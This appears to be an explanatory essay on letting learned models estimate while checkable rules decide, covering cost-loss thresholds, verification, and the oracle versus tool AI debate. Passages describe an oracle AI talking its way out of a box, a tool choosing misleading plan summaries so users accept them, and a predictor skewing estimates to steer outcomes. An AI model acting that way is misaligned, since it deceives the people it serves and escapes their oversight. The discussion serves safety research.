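# Letting AI models estimate while checkable rules decide

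## What it means to let a model estimate and a rule decide

Many AI systems go straight from what they observe to what they do. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training on data. It may turn camera images into steering commands, or read a customer's message and issue a refund. Some AI safety researchers propose splitting that job. A learned model would only estimate, predict or advise, and a separate part, simple enough for people to read and check, would choose the action. The appeal is that people could trust the part that acts without having to understand the network, although researchers disagree about how much safer this would make AI systems.

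Decision theory has separated estimating from deciding in much the same way since at least the 1940s. *Introduction to the Analysis of Probabilistic Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) describes a decision problem as having some data, an unknown quantity, a set of possible actions, and a utility function that scores each action against each value the unknown might take. For example, the data might be a patient's symptoms and the unknown a disease. Working out which disease is likely is a separate task from choosing a treatment, because the choice also depends on how much harm each treatment would do if the diagnosis were wrong.

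### From observation to action

Suppose a reservoir has a gate, and its operators have rain gauge readings, the water level and a weather forecast as observations. An *estimator*, meaning a learned model confined to this role, takes in the observations and outputs only an estimate, the probability p that the reservoir will flood within a day if the gate stays shut. A *decision rule*, the only part connected to the gate, uses p to decide whether to open it or leave it shut.

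Suppose that opening the gate costs 2, in whatever unit the operators like, and always prevents the flood. A flood costs 100. Opening then costs 2 for certain, while waiting costs 100 × p on average. So the rule opens the gate when 100 × p is more than 2, that is, when

p > 2/100 = 0.02.

At p = 0.05, waiting has an expected cost of 5 and opening costs 2, so the gate opens.

Weather forecasters call this the cost-loss model. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) says that any user of forecasts should take precautions when the probability of the bad event exceeds C/L, where C is the cost of the precaution and L is the loss it avoids. Information about costs is used only in the rule, and information about weather only in the estimate, so one forecast can serve people with very different stakes. For this reason, *GenCast* (2023), which describes a machine-learned weather model,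 reports the value of the model's forecasts across a range of cost-loss ratios. The same arithmetic applies to other subjects, and *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses it to decide whether to send an answer for review before releasing it. If the answer has a 0.30 chance of containing a fault, review is worthwhile when it costs 0.20 of the loss it would prevent, but not when it costs 0.40.

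The operators could instead have trained one network to output "open" or "shut" directly. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) mentions networks in this role, as controllers that choose an action in a given state. Such a network might match the rule on every day tested, but it would have no line where an operator could read or change the figure of 0.02. The network would be a *policy*, a mapping from situations to actions, and so are the estimator and the rule taken together. Splitting the policy this way lets operators read the rule, but the estimator remains opaque.

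A *world model* predicts what follows from a situation and an action. The reservoir estimator is a very small one, since it predicts a single consequence of a single action, leaving the gate shut. A fuller one would forecast the water level for every gate setting. An *agent* is a system that selects its outputs for the results they will bring about. The reservoir model would be an agent, even though it outputs only a number, if training had favoured low flood estimates because they keep the gate shut. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, base their proposal on the difference between honestly predicting the consequences of actions and making predictions in order to influence outcomes.

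### Why people can verify the rule and not the network

Verifying a system, in the strict sense, means proving that it has some property in every case, not only in the cases someone tried. According to *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017), a verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a precise statement of the property. It then returns yes or no, usually with a counterexample if the answer is no.

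For the gate rule, the system is one comparison, the environment supplies some number p between 0 and 1, and the property is that the gate opens exactly when 100p is more than 2. A line of algebra proves this for every value of p. Longer programs are harder to verify, but the effort required has been falling. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. A decision rule could therefore be much more complex than one comparison and still be checkable.

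A neural network also follows a precise sequence of instructions, so proofs about it are possible in principle. They are difficult partly because there are so many possible inputs. One way to check a network is to feed it inputs and observe the outputs without looking inside, but the number of possible texts multiplies with every added word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10^47 sequences of length ten. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier working this way must, in the worst case, query a number of inputs proportional to the whole set. The solution is to restrict the inputs to a set with enough structure for a proof to handle many at once.

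Another way is to analyze the network's internal calculations. Many networks consist largely of units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Each unit is therefore in one of two states, and the number of combinations doubles with every unit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, cite the standard result that verifying such networks is NP-complete, so every known complete method can take exponentially long. Faster methods compute a range that is certain to contain the network's output, but this range tends to grow wider than the true one. In their example, x and y each lie between −1 and 1, so x + y and x − y both lie between −2 and 2. Adding these two gives 2x, which also lies between −2 and 2, but a method that tracks only the ranges gives −4 to 4. After enough layers, the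 range can be too wide to prove anything. Researchers can still verify some modest networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin completed a proof for an image classifier, tiny compared with a large language model, by splitting its weights across two graphics processors.

Anthropic's interpretability team worked for years towards understanding networks as an engineer understands an engine, which people might hope would make proof unnecessary. By December 2026, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had shifted its priorities from fully understanding networks' mechanisms to research that could benefit safety sooner.

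More computing power would not remove every obstacle, because someone still has to write down the property to prove. Seshia and colleagues consider a module in a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects, and ask what its specification could be. The reservoir estimator has the same problem. The operators want p to match the real chance of a flood, and whether it does depends on rivers and storms as much as on the network. Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead, for example that the car keeps a minimum distance from every object. It is just as easy to specify that the reservoir does not flood, but proving it would require a trustworthy model of the weather. The operators turned to a learned estimator because they had no such model.

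### A correct rule and a wrong number

Suppose the estimator outputs 0.01 on a day when the true probability of a flood is 0.05. The rule computes an expected cost of 1 for waiting, compares it with 2, and leaves the gate shut, as it was verified to do. But the real expected cost of waiting is 5. Over a hundred such days, the operators should expect five floods, costing 500, whereas opening the gate every day would have cost 200. The proof established only that the action follows correctly from the estimate, so it does not guarantee a good outcome when the estimate is wrong.

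The harm depends less on the size of the error than on which side of the threshold the estimate falls. An output of 0.60 would be much further from the truth than 0.01, but it would do no damage that day because the gate should open anyway.

The operators need the model's probabilities to have *calibration*, which means that events given probability p happen about a fraction p of the time. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) states that acting at the cost-loss ratio is optimal if the forecast is perfectly calibrated, though the study did not adopt that threshold for operations. *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making* (2026) explains that making a model's outputs add up to one, as probabilities do, guarantees nothing about how often they are right. Calibration has to be measured under the conditions in which people will use the model.

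Calibration also doesn't ensure that an estimator distinguishes risky days from safe ones. Suppose it gives a 0.01 chance of a flood on each of a hundred days. On eighty of them a flood is impossible, and on the other twenty its chance is 0.05. The expected number of floods is one, which matches the estimates, so the estimator is perfectly calibrated. But the rule keeps the gate shut on the twenty risky days, when more accurate estimates would have led it to open the gate.

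Bad readings have caused real reservoirs to fail. In December 2005, the upper reservoir of the Taum Sauk hydroelectric plant in Missouri overflowed while its pumps were still filling it, and it emptied through a breach within 25 minutes. The water-level sensors had come loose and read too low. The backup probes meant to stop the pumps were higher than the lowest point of the wall, so water spilled over without triggering them. The shutdown program also had a weakness, because it required both probes to trip, but even a flawless program would have failed with the same readings.

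A learned estimator may give a wrong number because it has seen too few storms, or because its training favoured outputs that keep the gate shut. The rule receives 0.01 in both cases and does the same thing. The town below the dam would need protection from both kinds of error, but Bengio and colleagues limit their safety argument to the danger that a model steers events, and exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

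### A program, a person or a veto

The proposal comes in three versions, and they differ in what happens to the estimate once the model has produced it.

In one version a program decides, as in the reservoir example. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this type. A language model turns past cases and the current case into lists of numbers. A second network, LimiX-2, uses those lists and the known answers to the past cases to estimate the probability of each possible answer to the current one. A rule then picks the most probable answer. The tasks include judging whether any of the software functions on offer fits a user's request. Across 50 benchmarks the system averaged 84.92% accuracy, against 78.80% for the same language model when it read examples in its prompt and answered directly. Part of that gap came from the larger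 number of past cases the system could use; with identical cases it reached 82.33%. The aim was accuracy rather than safety, so the result mainly suggests that the split need not reduce accuracy where the possible answers form a fixed list. Picking the most probable answer would be a bad rule for the reservoir, because it would keep the gate shut at p = 0.05 and until p passed 0.5.

In another version, a person decides and the model's output is advice. Writers on AI safety have long discussed similar arrangements, called oracle AI (an AI restricted to answering questions) and tool AI (one that displays options for a person to choose from). One example is the dam at Lake Mendocino in northern California. CW3E's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Using Ensemble Streamflow Predictions* (2020) describes the software, which takes 61 forecasts of the next fifteen days' river flow, runs each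 through a model of the reservoir, and calculates the risk of reaching critical levels. The simplest way to get a probability from a set of forecasts is to count the share of runs in which the event happens, as *MW-Nowcast* (2026) does for extreme rain. Three floods in 61 runs would give 0.049, and one would give 0.016, just under the threshold of 0.02.

In simulations of 1985 to 2010, the software set the releases itself and kept the risk within fixed tolerances. Median storage at the end of the flood season was 33% higher than under the existing rules, with no marked change in flooding downstream. At the actual dam, according to Sonoma Water's *Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations*, the agency uses the forecasts to draft recommendations, which water managers at the US Army Corps of Engineers then consider. The dam's written rules changed in October 2025. According to Scripps Institution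 of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025), they now let the Corps hold an extra 11,650 acre-feet of water, at its discretion, when the forecasts and tools indicate that this is safe. Sonoma Water puts the first-year gain in storage at 20%. The same arrangement could use forecasts from either a physics model or a neural network.

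In the remaining version, the model's estimate is used only to veto actions. Another system proposes an action, the model estimates the chance that it will cause harm, and a rule blocks it if the estimate is too high. Bengio and colleagues plan to use the predictor in their Scientist AI design as this kind of guardrail. The rule compares the predicted probability of harm if the system acts with the probability if it abstains, and withholds the output when the difference exceeds a set limit. At the reservoir, a planning program might propose a week of gate settings, and the rule would reject any plan with a flood probability above 0.02. The estimator doesn't help devise the plans. A veto also requires a safe alternative to the rejected action. If the water is rising, rejecting every plan leaves the gate shut, which may be the most dangerous choice.

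The reservoir is a convenient case because it has two actions and known costs, and the storm does not react to the forecast. Whether the proposal works more widely depends on questions that the example leaves open. Is it worth confining a capable model to answering questions when others will build models that act? Where does estimating stop and deciding begin if the model also chooses what to mention? How can engineers train a predictor that gains nothing from the effects of its answers, and what should they ask it when publishing the answer changes the outcome? How can they turn a model's output into numbers that a rule can use, and then write a rule whose provable properties matter? Where a person makes the final choice, how much of a check is that person? What test would reveal an estimator that shapes its answers to influence what happens? How much of the separation between estimating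 and deciding remains when nobody can list the possible actions, or the unacceptable outcomes, in advance?

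## Deciding whether to confine a model to answering questions

A reservoir's operators lose very little by confining a flood model to forecasts, because a person or a simple program can operate the gate. The choice is harder when a model can also plan, write software and do research. Confinement might prevent a disaster, or it might only shift the work to a competitor whose model acts by itself. Researchers have argued about this for well over a decade, usually about AI far more capable than any they could test.

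### A box that lets answers out

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examine oracle AI, which can only answer questions. They start from the premise that machines could probably surpass human intelligence. A system that far surpassed it would have great power over the future, and its goals might be flawed. Making such goals safe had proved harder than researchers expected, so an oracle looked like a smaller problem to try. They consider various methods of control and conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

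Confining a model to answering questions may not make it safe, because people act on the answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) supposes that engineers have built a perfect "box", so that the AI can affect the world only through its replies. In the paper's pessimistic case, the oracle is an agent that gets its highest possible reward for escaping, and at least one of its possible replies would eventually lead someone to release it. In informal games, one person has played the oracle and tried to talk another into letting it out, and the oracle players won surprisingly often. These games don't measure how often a real system would succeed, but they make it hard to assume that a text channel is harmless. The pessimistic case depends on the oracle being an agent, an assumption that Holden Karnofsky attacked.

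### Karnofsky's case for tools

Karnofsky was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 he criticized the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for assuming that any such AI would be an agent. He proposed "tool AI" as an alternative, and LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate took place, credits him with the term.

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* discusses Karnofsky's example of Google Maps. The program scores possible routes on things like distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting to get another. The program has no goal that tricking the driver would serve.

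Karnofsky then compared two programs, an agent and a tool, whose code could differ by a single line at the end. Both calculate which action would maximize some quantity P, given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarizes the calculation for a person, including the action's likely results and some alternatives that also score well.

The argument holds only if planning consists of listing actions and scoring them before carrying any out, programmers can separate the scoring from the execution, and a program that ends by displaying its results has no incentive to mislead the reader. Karnofsky found the first assumption intuitive but was not highly confident about it. If all three hold, even an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual work, could run as a tool. Karnofsky thought it would be extraordinarily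 useful and far safer than the same system running as an agent.

Karnofsky also answered the objection that a planner may need more data to score its options well, and that collecting data is itself an action. His tool would work with the data it already had. If more would help, it would display a proposal to collect some and explain why. Once people had seen that its proposals in some area were reliable, they could let it collect data there without asking.

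The part about separating the steps is the most outdated. In an exchange the year before (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Karnofsky expected people to build such a system by working out what general intelligence consists of and then writing it down as an algorithm. Learning by trial and error seemed infeasible to him because it would require a perfect simulation of the real world. Engineers instead trained large networks on human text. Nobody wrote the calculation these networks perform, so the code has no scoring loop with an "execute" line to delete. Engineers can still keep the network's output away from anything that acts, but they can't tell from the code whether training has favoured outputs for their effects on readers.

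Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped found Skype, objected that a trivial "master" program could turn a tool into an agent by asking it what to do and then doing it. Karnofsky agreed that the tool would be enormously dangerous, mainly because a person could use it to gain control of the world. But he thought Google Maps would not drive a car unless someone connected the two, and he called doing so "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Building driverless cars was not easy, but it was tempting enough that Alphabet, which owns Google Maps, now runs driverless taxis.

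### Whether people can check a plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky the same year. According to LessWrong's summary, he argued that tool AI has much the same specification and safety problems as other designs.

Yudkowsky first argued that a planner can't list and score every possible action. With a Rubik's Cube, for example, anyone can count the moves in a solution, but researchers took about thirty years to find a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves. Real-world plans have far more possibilities and no simple measure of distance to the goal. A program that plans better than people would have to find good plans without examining most of the alternatives, and it might need to invent new algorithms to do so. Its plan would depend on how it searched as well as on what the user asked for.

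This is a good argument that a powerful tool would be hard to understand, but a weaker one that it would pursue goals of its own. Yudkowsky earlier claimed that even a question-answering AI needs goals to decide how to think. But a chess program decides which positions to examine next, and that doesn't give it goals for what happens after the game.

A plan can also be hard to explain. If a chess program recommends moving a pawn and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible positions. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to tell from the sequence whether the protein will fold as predicted. The designers could require plans that users understand, but then the program has to model its users and choose explanations by how they affect those users.

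In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong thought that summarizing a superintelligent tool's plans for its users was nearly the whole problem. The tool's best plan would be a list of instructions to fund a certain laboratory, email a certain politician or type a sequence of commands, with no label such as "cure all diseases" or "kill all humans". Users would depend on the tool to explain where those steps led. If its designers defined a good summary as one that people would later agree was good, the highest-scoring plan might be one that changed people's minds so that they agreed.

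How serious this is depends on what the program scores. Suppose plan A would produce 100 units of the measure P if someone carried it out, but users would reject it if they understood it. Plan B would produce 60, and users would accept it. If the program scores each plan by how much P it would produce if carried out, it ranks A first, and the users turn it down. Now suppose the program instead scores each description it could display by how much P there will be afterward. An honest description of A scores 0, because nobody will follow it, and an honest description of B scores 60. A misleading description of A scores 100, so the program displays that, even though no programmer told it to deceive anyone. Karnofsky's claim that the program has no incentive to deceive is correct for the first kind of program, which is the kind he had in mind. Armstrong's warning applies fully to the second.

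Even the first program could leave out what its users would care about most. Katja Grace makes a related point in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a reading-group guide to a book by Nick Bostrom. Suppose an AI's plan would have catastrophic results because the AI has misunderstood what people value. When it previews the plan, it has to choose which details to show, because the future is too large to describe in full. The preview helps only if the AI knows that a detail might bother people but isn't sure whether it would. If it doesn't know that the detail matters, it has no reason to mention it.

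Still, people can sometimes check an answer without understanding it. A laboratory can make the protein and see how it folds. A proof-checking program can test each step of a proof that no mathematician has read. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) limits its analysis to oracles that perform mathematical computations, partly in the hope of learning something about more powerful ones. But mathematics is unusually well suited to this kind of checking. A plan to reorganize a country's food supply has no equivalent of a proof checker, and a trial big enough to be informative could itself cause the harm it was meant to detect.

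*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) suggests a way to study advice that people can only partly check. A player gets advice from an oracle that may be helpful or hostile, and knows the odds but not which one it is. Hostile oracles are common enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it. A good player might still benefit, for instance by examining each suggested move and playing it only if it seems sound. A weak player is less likely to spot a trap. If this carries over to other subjects, oracles that might be hostile are most useful to people who are nearly good enough to do without them.

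Yudkowsky's remaining argument was that nobody knew how to build a safe oracle. It would need to model the world, work out what users meant, search for plans and explain them, and each of those could go wrong much as it could in an agent. Ruling out self-modification would remove only part of the work. This shows that confinement isn't an easy substitute for research on safe design, although it doesn't show that a safe oracle is as hard to build as a safe agent. The problem remains in Bengio and colleagues' design for a predictor, which relies on a step that labels each piece of training text as either a direct observation or somebody's claim. They set out what the step must achieve but have no finished algorithm for it.

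### Oracles, genies and bounded services

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists oracles among several types of advanced AI. According to *Superintelligence 15*, the others include genies, which carry out a command and then wait for the next, and sovereigns, which act on their own, possibly towards distant objectives. Bostrom considered a genie more dangerous than an oracle. If people would have to confine the genie anyway, they might as well ask for a blueprint and build what they want themselves.

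But Bostrom thought the types were harder to rank by safety than they appear. Each could more or less emulate the others, since a genie can obey a command to answer questions and an oracle can explain how to build a genie. An oracle that works perfectly can also help a malicious owner. A tool could be dangerous even without a goal, if its search was powerful enough to find harmful plans its designers had not imagined. Bostrom therefore saw confinement as one of several methods of control, and insufficient on its own.

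Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether advanced AI would be a single all-purpose system. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) describes his *Reframing Superintelligence*, in which AI takes the form of many separate services, some superhuman. Google Translate and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, were different systems, and Drexler saw no reason to combine them. A service would turn inputs into outputs without needing the goal structure an agent needs to operate independently.

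The prediction about separate systems has not held up well. By late 2026 the same model can translate a letter, write a program and prove a theorem, because training one large network on everything turned out to work. A company can still offer a bounded service by giving a general model one document, accepting one translation and ending the session. But Drexler's services would have been limited by their abilities, in the way that AlphaGo can't send email because it never learned how. The general model is limited only by its access, and the company could connect it to an email account at any time.

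### Whether agents win

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that customers will pay more for AI that acts. It separately argues that an AI that can choose actions will learn and compute better than one that can't, even when the task is answering questions.

The economic claim is mainly about speed. Requiring a person's approval slows a process down, and the proportional slowdown grows as models get better and faster. Suppose a model takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it. Removing the person cuts the total from ten minutes to nine, so the process runs about 11% faster. If a better model prepares the decision a hundred times faster, in 5.4 seconds, the person's minute becomes 92% of the total, and removing the person makes the process about twelve times as fast.

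Besides speed, human error is a reason to let models act rather than only answer questions. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, sometimes just a misclick, increasingly decided games. People also generally want a result rather than advice on how to get it, as when a driver wants to reach a destination. Gwern thought regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow the adoption of agents, but expected the pressure to use them never to go away.

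By late 2026, the leading companies' models work as agents as well as chatbots. They run code, operate other software and work on a task for hours at a time, sometimes in teams, and developers give them whole programming jobs. Together with the driverless taxis, this is good evidence for the economic claim. As late as 2023, a sceptic could have said that Karnofsky's picture fit the facts better, because chatbots could write about almost anything but did nothing between questions.

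There are exceptions, and they seem to be the ones Gwern expected. At Lake Mendocino, the Army Corps of Engineers still makes the final decision. The forecasts look days ahead, so an hour of human deliberation does little harm. The Corps also has to follow written rules and consider the safety of a town downstream. One dam is too few to generalize from, but it shows that an institution can keep people in charge when a mistake would do much more harm than a delay.

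The spread of agents is much better evidence about incentives than about safety. A company that buys an agent weighs the benefits against the harms it expects to bear itself. It has less reason to count harms to strangers, or a small chance of a catastrophe that would fall on everyone. So agents could succeed in the market even if they are considerably more dangerous than tools, and their success doesn't show that tools are safe. It also doesn't establish the claim about ability, because companies often sell the same underlying model as both a chatbot and an agent.

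### Whether agents also learn better

Gwern supports the claim about ability with examples from many levels of a system. A network can concentrate on the most relevant parts of its input within a single calculation, a technique called attention. A training algorithm can pick the examples that will teach the network most. An experimenter can use early results to decide what to measure next.

The reservoir offers a small case of this. Suppose the operators can afford 100 readings of the flow in two streams and want to estimate the combined inflow. Single readings have a variance of 9 on one stream and 1 on the other. The variance of an average is the variance of one reading divided by the number of readings, so 50 readings on each stream give the combined estimate a variance of

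9/50 + 1/50 = 0.20.

Taking 75 readings on the erratic stream and 25 on the steady one gives

9/75 + 1/25 = 0.16.

The same budget yields a better estimate because someone chose where to look. Gwern says the gain can be 50% or more in other cases.

Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose only to answer, in which case it performs like a tool, and it can do better where acting helps. He notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The proof also covers only the best performance an agent could achieve, so it leaves out harm that an agent may do by acting badly while it is still learning and that a tool couldn't do.

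More importantly, "action" covers very different things in these examples. Attention is a choice made inside the network's calculation, so an oracle can use it as freely as an agent can. Choosing which stream to measure affects what happens outside the calculation, but it doesn't require a learned agent. Once a few trial readings have given an estimate of each stream's standard deviation, a fixed formula can divide the readings in proportion to those deviations, here 3 to 1. A system whose learned part never acts may therefore get much of the advantage that Gwern attributes to agents.

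Bengio and colleagues, writing for Bengio's organization LawZero, propose a system along these lines. The learned predictor sits inside a *scaffold*, which is ordinary program code that determines what to ask the predictor and what to do with its answers. The scaffold can also use other tools, for example to run a search or order a measurement, and include the results in its next question. Any goal-directed behaviour the system needs belongs in this code, where people can audit it. The predictor trains on a fixed dataset. Observed consequences of its answers may be added to the data for a future training run, but no run rewards the predictor for causing them.

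This is a reasonable answer to the claim that only agents can gather information. It doesn't show that the arrangement would match an agent that learns continuously from its own actions, and because the paper is theoretical, it doesn't establish how large any gap would be. The paper also excludes the safety of agentic scaffolds from its argument, which is a large exclusion if the scaffold has to make nontrivial decisions. Dividing readings between two streams takes one line of code, but no one can write down a formula for choosing the next experiment in cancer research. A scaffold would probably have to query the predictor about which experiment looks most promising, so much of the decision would still depend on the predictor.

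Recent training practice gives Gwern some further support. Companies now improve models at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, and the models have become much better at answering hard questions as a result. But rewarding a proof that passes a checker is different from rewarding a change in what people do, so this doesn't establish that a good oracle has to learn from its influence on the world. Avoiding such rewards also may not be enough to keep a model passive. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an early large language model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents.

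### If everyone else builds agents

Steve Byrnes argues in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019) that oracles are worth pursuing even though agents would have an economic advantage. He assumes that engineers can make oracles honest and asks only whether competition makes them pointless. His main reply is that every safe design has this problem, because a cautious agent will be less effective than a reckless one and someone will always have a reason to build the reckless one. He argues that society has to agree to stop somewhere, and that oracles would already bring many of the benefits, including advice on how to design better oracles or a safe agent.

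He gave two reasons why stopping at oracles might be easier than stopping later. First, a rogue employee could quite easily remove the restraints from a cautious agent, whereas making an oracle dangerous would take more work. Second, a rule that an AGI may only put pixels on a screen is clear enough that outside auditors would have some chance of checking it. A rule about how cautious an agent has to be would be much harder to write.

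In 2022 Byrnes added a note that the post had some errors and no longer reflected his thinking, so it is best read as a set of arguments rather than his position. The argument about extra work seems weak now. Byrnes himself said it was hard to judge how large that barrier was, and companies have since turned chatbots into agents by adding some software and further training. The argument about clear rules is better, because an auditor can more easily check whether a computer has a network connection than whether an agent is suitably modest.

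The pixel rule applies only to AGI, since Byrnes did not want to ban ordinary robots and automated systems. A commenter replied that no clear line separates narrow AI from AGI, so a company profiting from steady upgrades would insist that the next one was still narrow, especially if its competitors were making the same upgrade. Byrnes admitted that he wasn't sure how to draw the line.

Tool AI has since become a policy proposal. Its advocates want governments to prevent the development of AI that is autonomous, general-purpose and smarter than humans, and to favour powerful tools that people control. They point out that governments already limit nuclear technology and human bioengineering. A law would address the economic argument, because a company that gave up agents would no longer lose business to a rival that kept them.

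The main objection is that such a law would be hard to enforce, particularly between countries. Any country that ignored the limit would gain the advantages Gwern describes, and it could do much of the preparation lawfully by building better tools. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, conspicuous plants, whereas someone who already has a capable model may need only software to make it act. Another commenter on Byrnes suggested controlling computer chips, which come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity when run in large numbers. This could limit who trains powerful models, but it would help less in detecting whether a licensed data centre was running oracles or agents, because both use the same chips.

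### When confinement is worth its cost

The cost-loss arithmetic for the reservoir gate also works here. Let L be the loss from a disaster, and let c be what confinement costs in delay and lost work. Confining the model is worthwhile when

(probability of disaster with an agent − probability with an oracle) × L > c.

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000, and its probability is 0.01 with an agent and 0.004 with an oracle, a model confined to answering questions. Confinement reduces the expected loss by 6, so it is worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to 5. If tired reviewers approve more bad plans and the oracle's probability rises to 0.006, confinement reduces the expected loss by only 4 and is no longer worthwhile. Competition can also reduce the benefit. If half of the work moves to a rival's agent, which carries the original risk, the benefit falls from 6 to 3.

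Nobody knows these probabilities for very capable AI, and the participants in the dispute would estimate them differently. Karnofsky expected a large gap between agent and oracle. Armstrong thought a tool would be "slightly safer" than an agent, "but not by much". Much of their disagreement is about whether the model selects its answers for their effects on people. If it does, an oracle's probability of disaster may be close to an agent's, and confinement mostly adds delay.

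There is a good case for confining an honest model to answering questions if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, the decision can wait for a person, and a wrong action would do serious damage or be impossible to undo. A decision about a dam gate usually meets the last two conditions, and one about a proposed drug can meet all three. The operator also has to control what other software can connect to the model, and rivals need to face similar limits or have little chance of taking over the work. A shop deciding whether to refund ten dollars meets hardly any of these conditions, and it can let an agent act and accept the occasional mistake.

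## Drawing the line between estimates and decisions

Once designers decide to confine a model to estimating, they have to choose what it will estimate. The reservoir model outputs the probability of a flood, but it could output something closer to a measurement or to an instruction. This choice determines how much of the decision people can still read and change.

### Four places to draw the line

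| What the model estimates | At the reservoir | What people still write in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The present state | The water level and inflow now | How water moves, what counts as a flood, and the costs |
| The result of each action | Tomorrow's water level for each gate setting | What counts as a flood, and the costs |
| The probability of a named harm | The chance of a flood for each gate setting | The costs |
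| The value of each action | The expected cost of each gate setting | "Pick the lowest" |

Control engineers have long separated estimating a system's present state from choosing an action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the classic result, called the separation principle. One component estimates the state from noisy readings, and another calculates the action as if that estimate were correct. This combination is optimal if the system is linear, the noise follows a bell curve and the penalty grows with the square of the error.

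A reservoir breaks the last condition, because the cost jumps when water passes the top of the wall. Suppose the best estimate of the inflow would bring the water to a metre below the top, but there is a 5% chance of an inflow large enough to overflow. A controller that treats the best estimate as the truth leaves the gate shut, even though it should open the gate according to the cost-loss arithmetic. So the estimator has to give the rule the whole range of possible states with their probabilities, and the rule has to use them.

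If the model predicts the result of each action, it also replaces the engineers' equations for how water moves. The engineers can't read the model as they could the equations, but they can compare each forecast with the next day's water level. If the model predicts the probability of a flood, its training data also determine what counts as a flood. A model trained on records of flooding in the town gives no warning about farmland. Operators could add the farmland by changing the rule if they had forecasts of the water level, but with only flood probabilities they would need a new model.

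A model that estimates value combines the flood probability and the costs in its output. At a flood probability of 0.05, it would output an expected cost of 2 for opening the gate and 5 for waiting. The operators couldn't tell whether the 5 came from a 0.05 chance of losing 100 or a 0.025 chance of losing 200. If a new hospital doubled the loss from a flood, they would have to retrain the model, whereas with a model that estimated only the flood probability, they could lower the threshold for opening the gate from 0.02 to 0.01.

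Value also depends on later decisions. In reinforcement learning, the value of an action usually means the total reward expected from then on, so the value of leaving the gate shut on Monday depends on what happens to the gate on Tuesday. The model's estimate therefore includes an assumption about Tuesday's decision.

Picking the action with the highest learned value amounts to following a learned policy. Any policy can be written this way by assigning a value of 1 to the action it would choose and 0 to the others. Engineers could verify the line of code that picks the highest value, but they would learn nothing from the proof about what the system will do.

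Designers still have a reason to move down the table, because each step up requires people to write something they may not know how to write, such as equations for a river or a price for a flooded home.

### A value judgement inside a forecast

Choosing what a model predicts can involve a value judgement, even when the model doesn't rate how good or bad the outcomes are. This was the case with an algorithm used across American health care.

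Many health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use software to decide whom to consider. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such program at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Under the program's decision rule, patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrolment, and doctors considered the others above the 55th.

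The score predicted future health-care costs well. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But the Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, and the researchers calculated that the figure would have been 46.5% without the bias.

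The percentile rule worked as written, and the forecasts were calibrated for cost, but cost was the wrong target. The hospital wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, which depends on what the program would change. Health systems assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most, and the developers then used cost to represent sickness. Using cost this way treats a sick person who gets little care as someone who needs little. That choice is a judgement about who deserves help, though perhaps nobody intended it as one, and it appears nowhere in the rule.

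*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* treats the case as a well-known example of label bias, in which the outcome that developers train on differs from the one they care about. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results. Checking the scores against costs would not have revealed it. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a target that combined costs with chronic conditions. By one measure, the new target reduced the bias by 86%.

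### Turning a predictor into an agent

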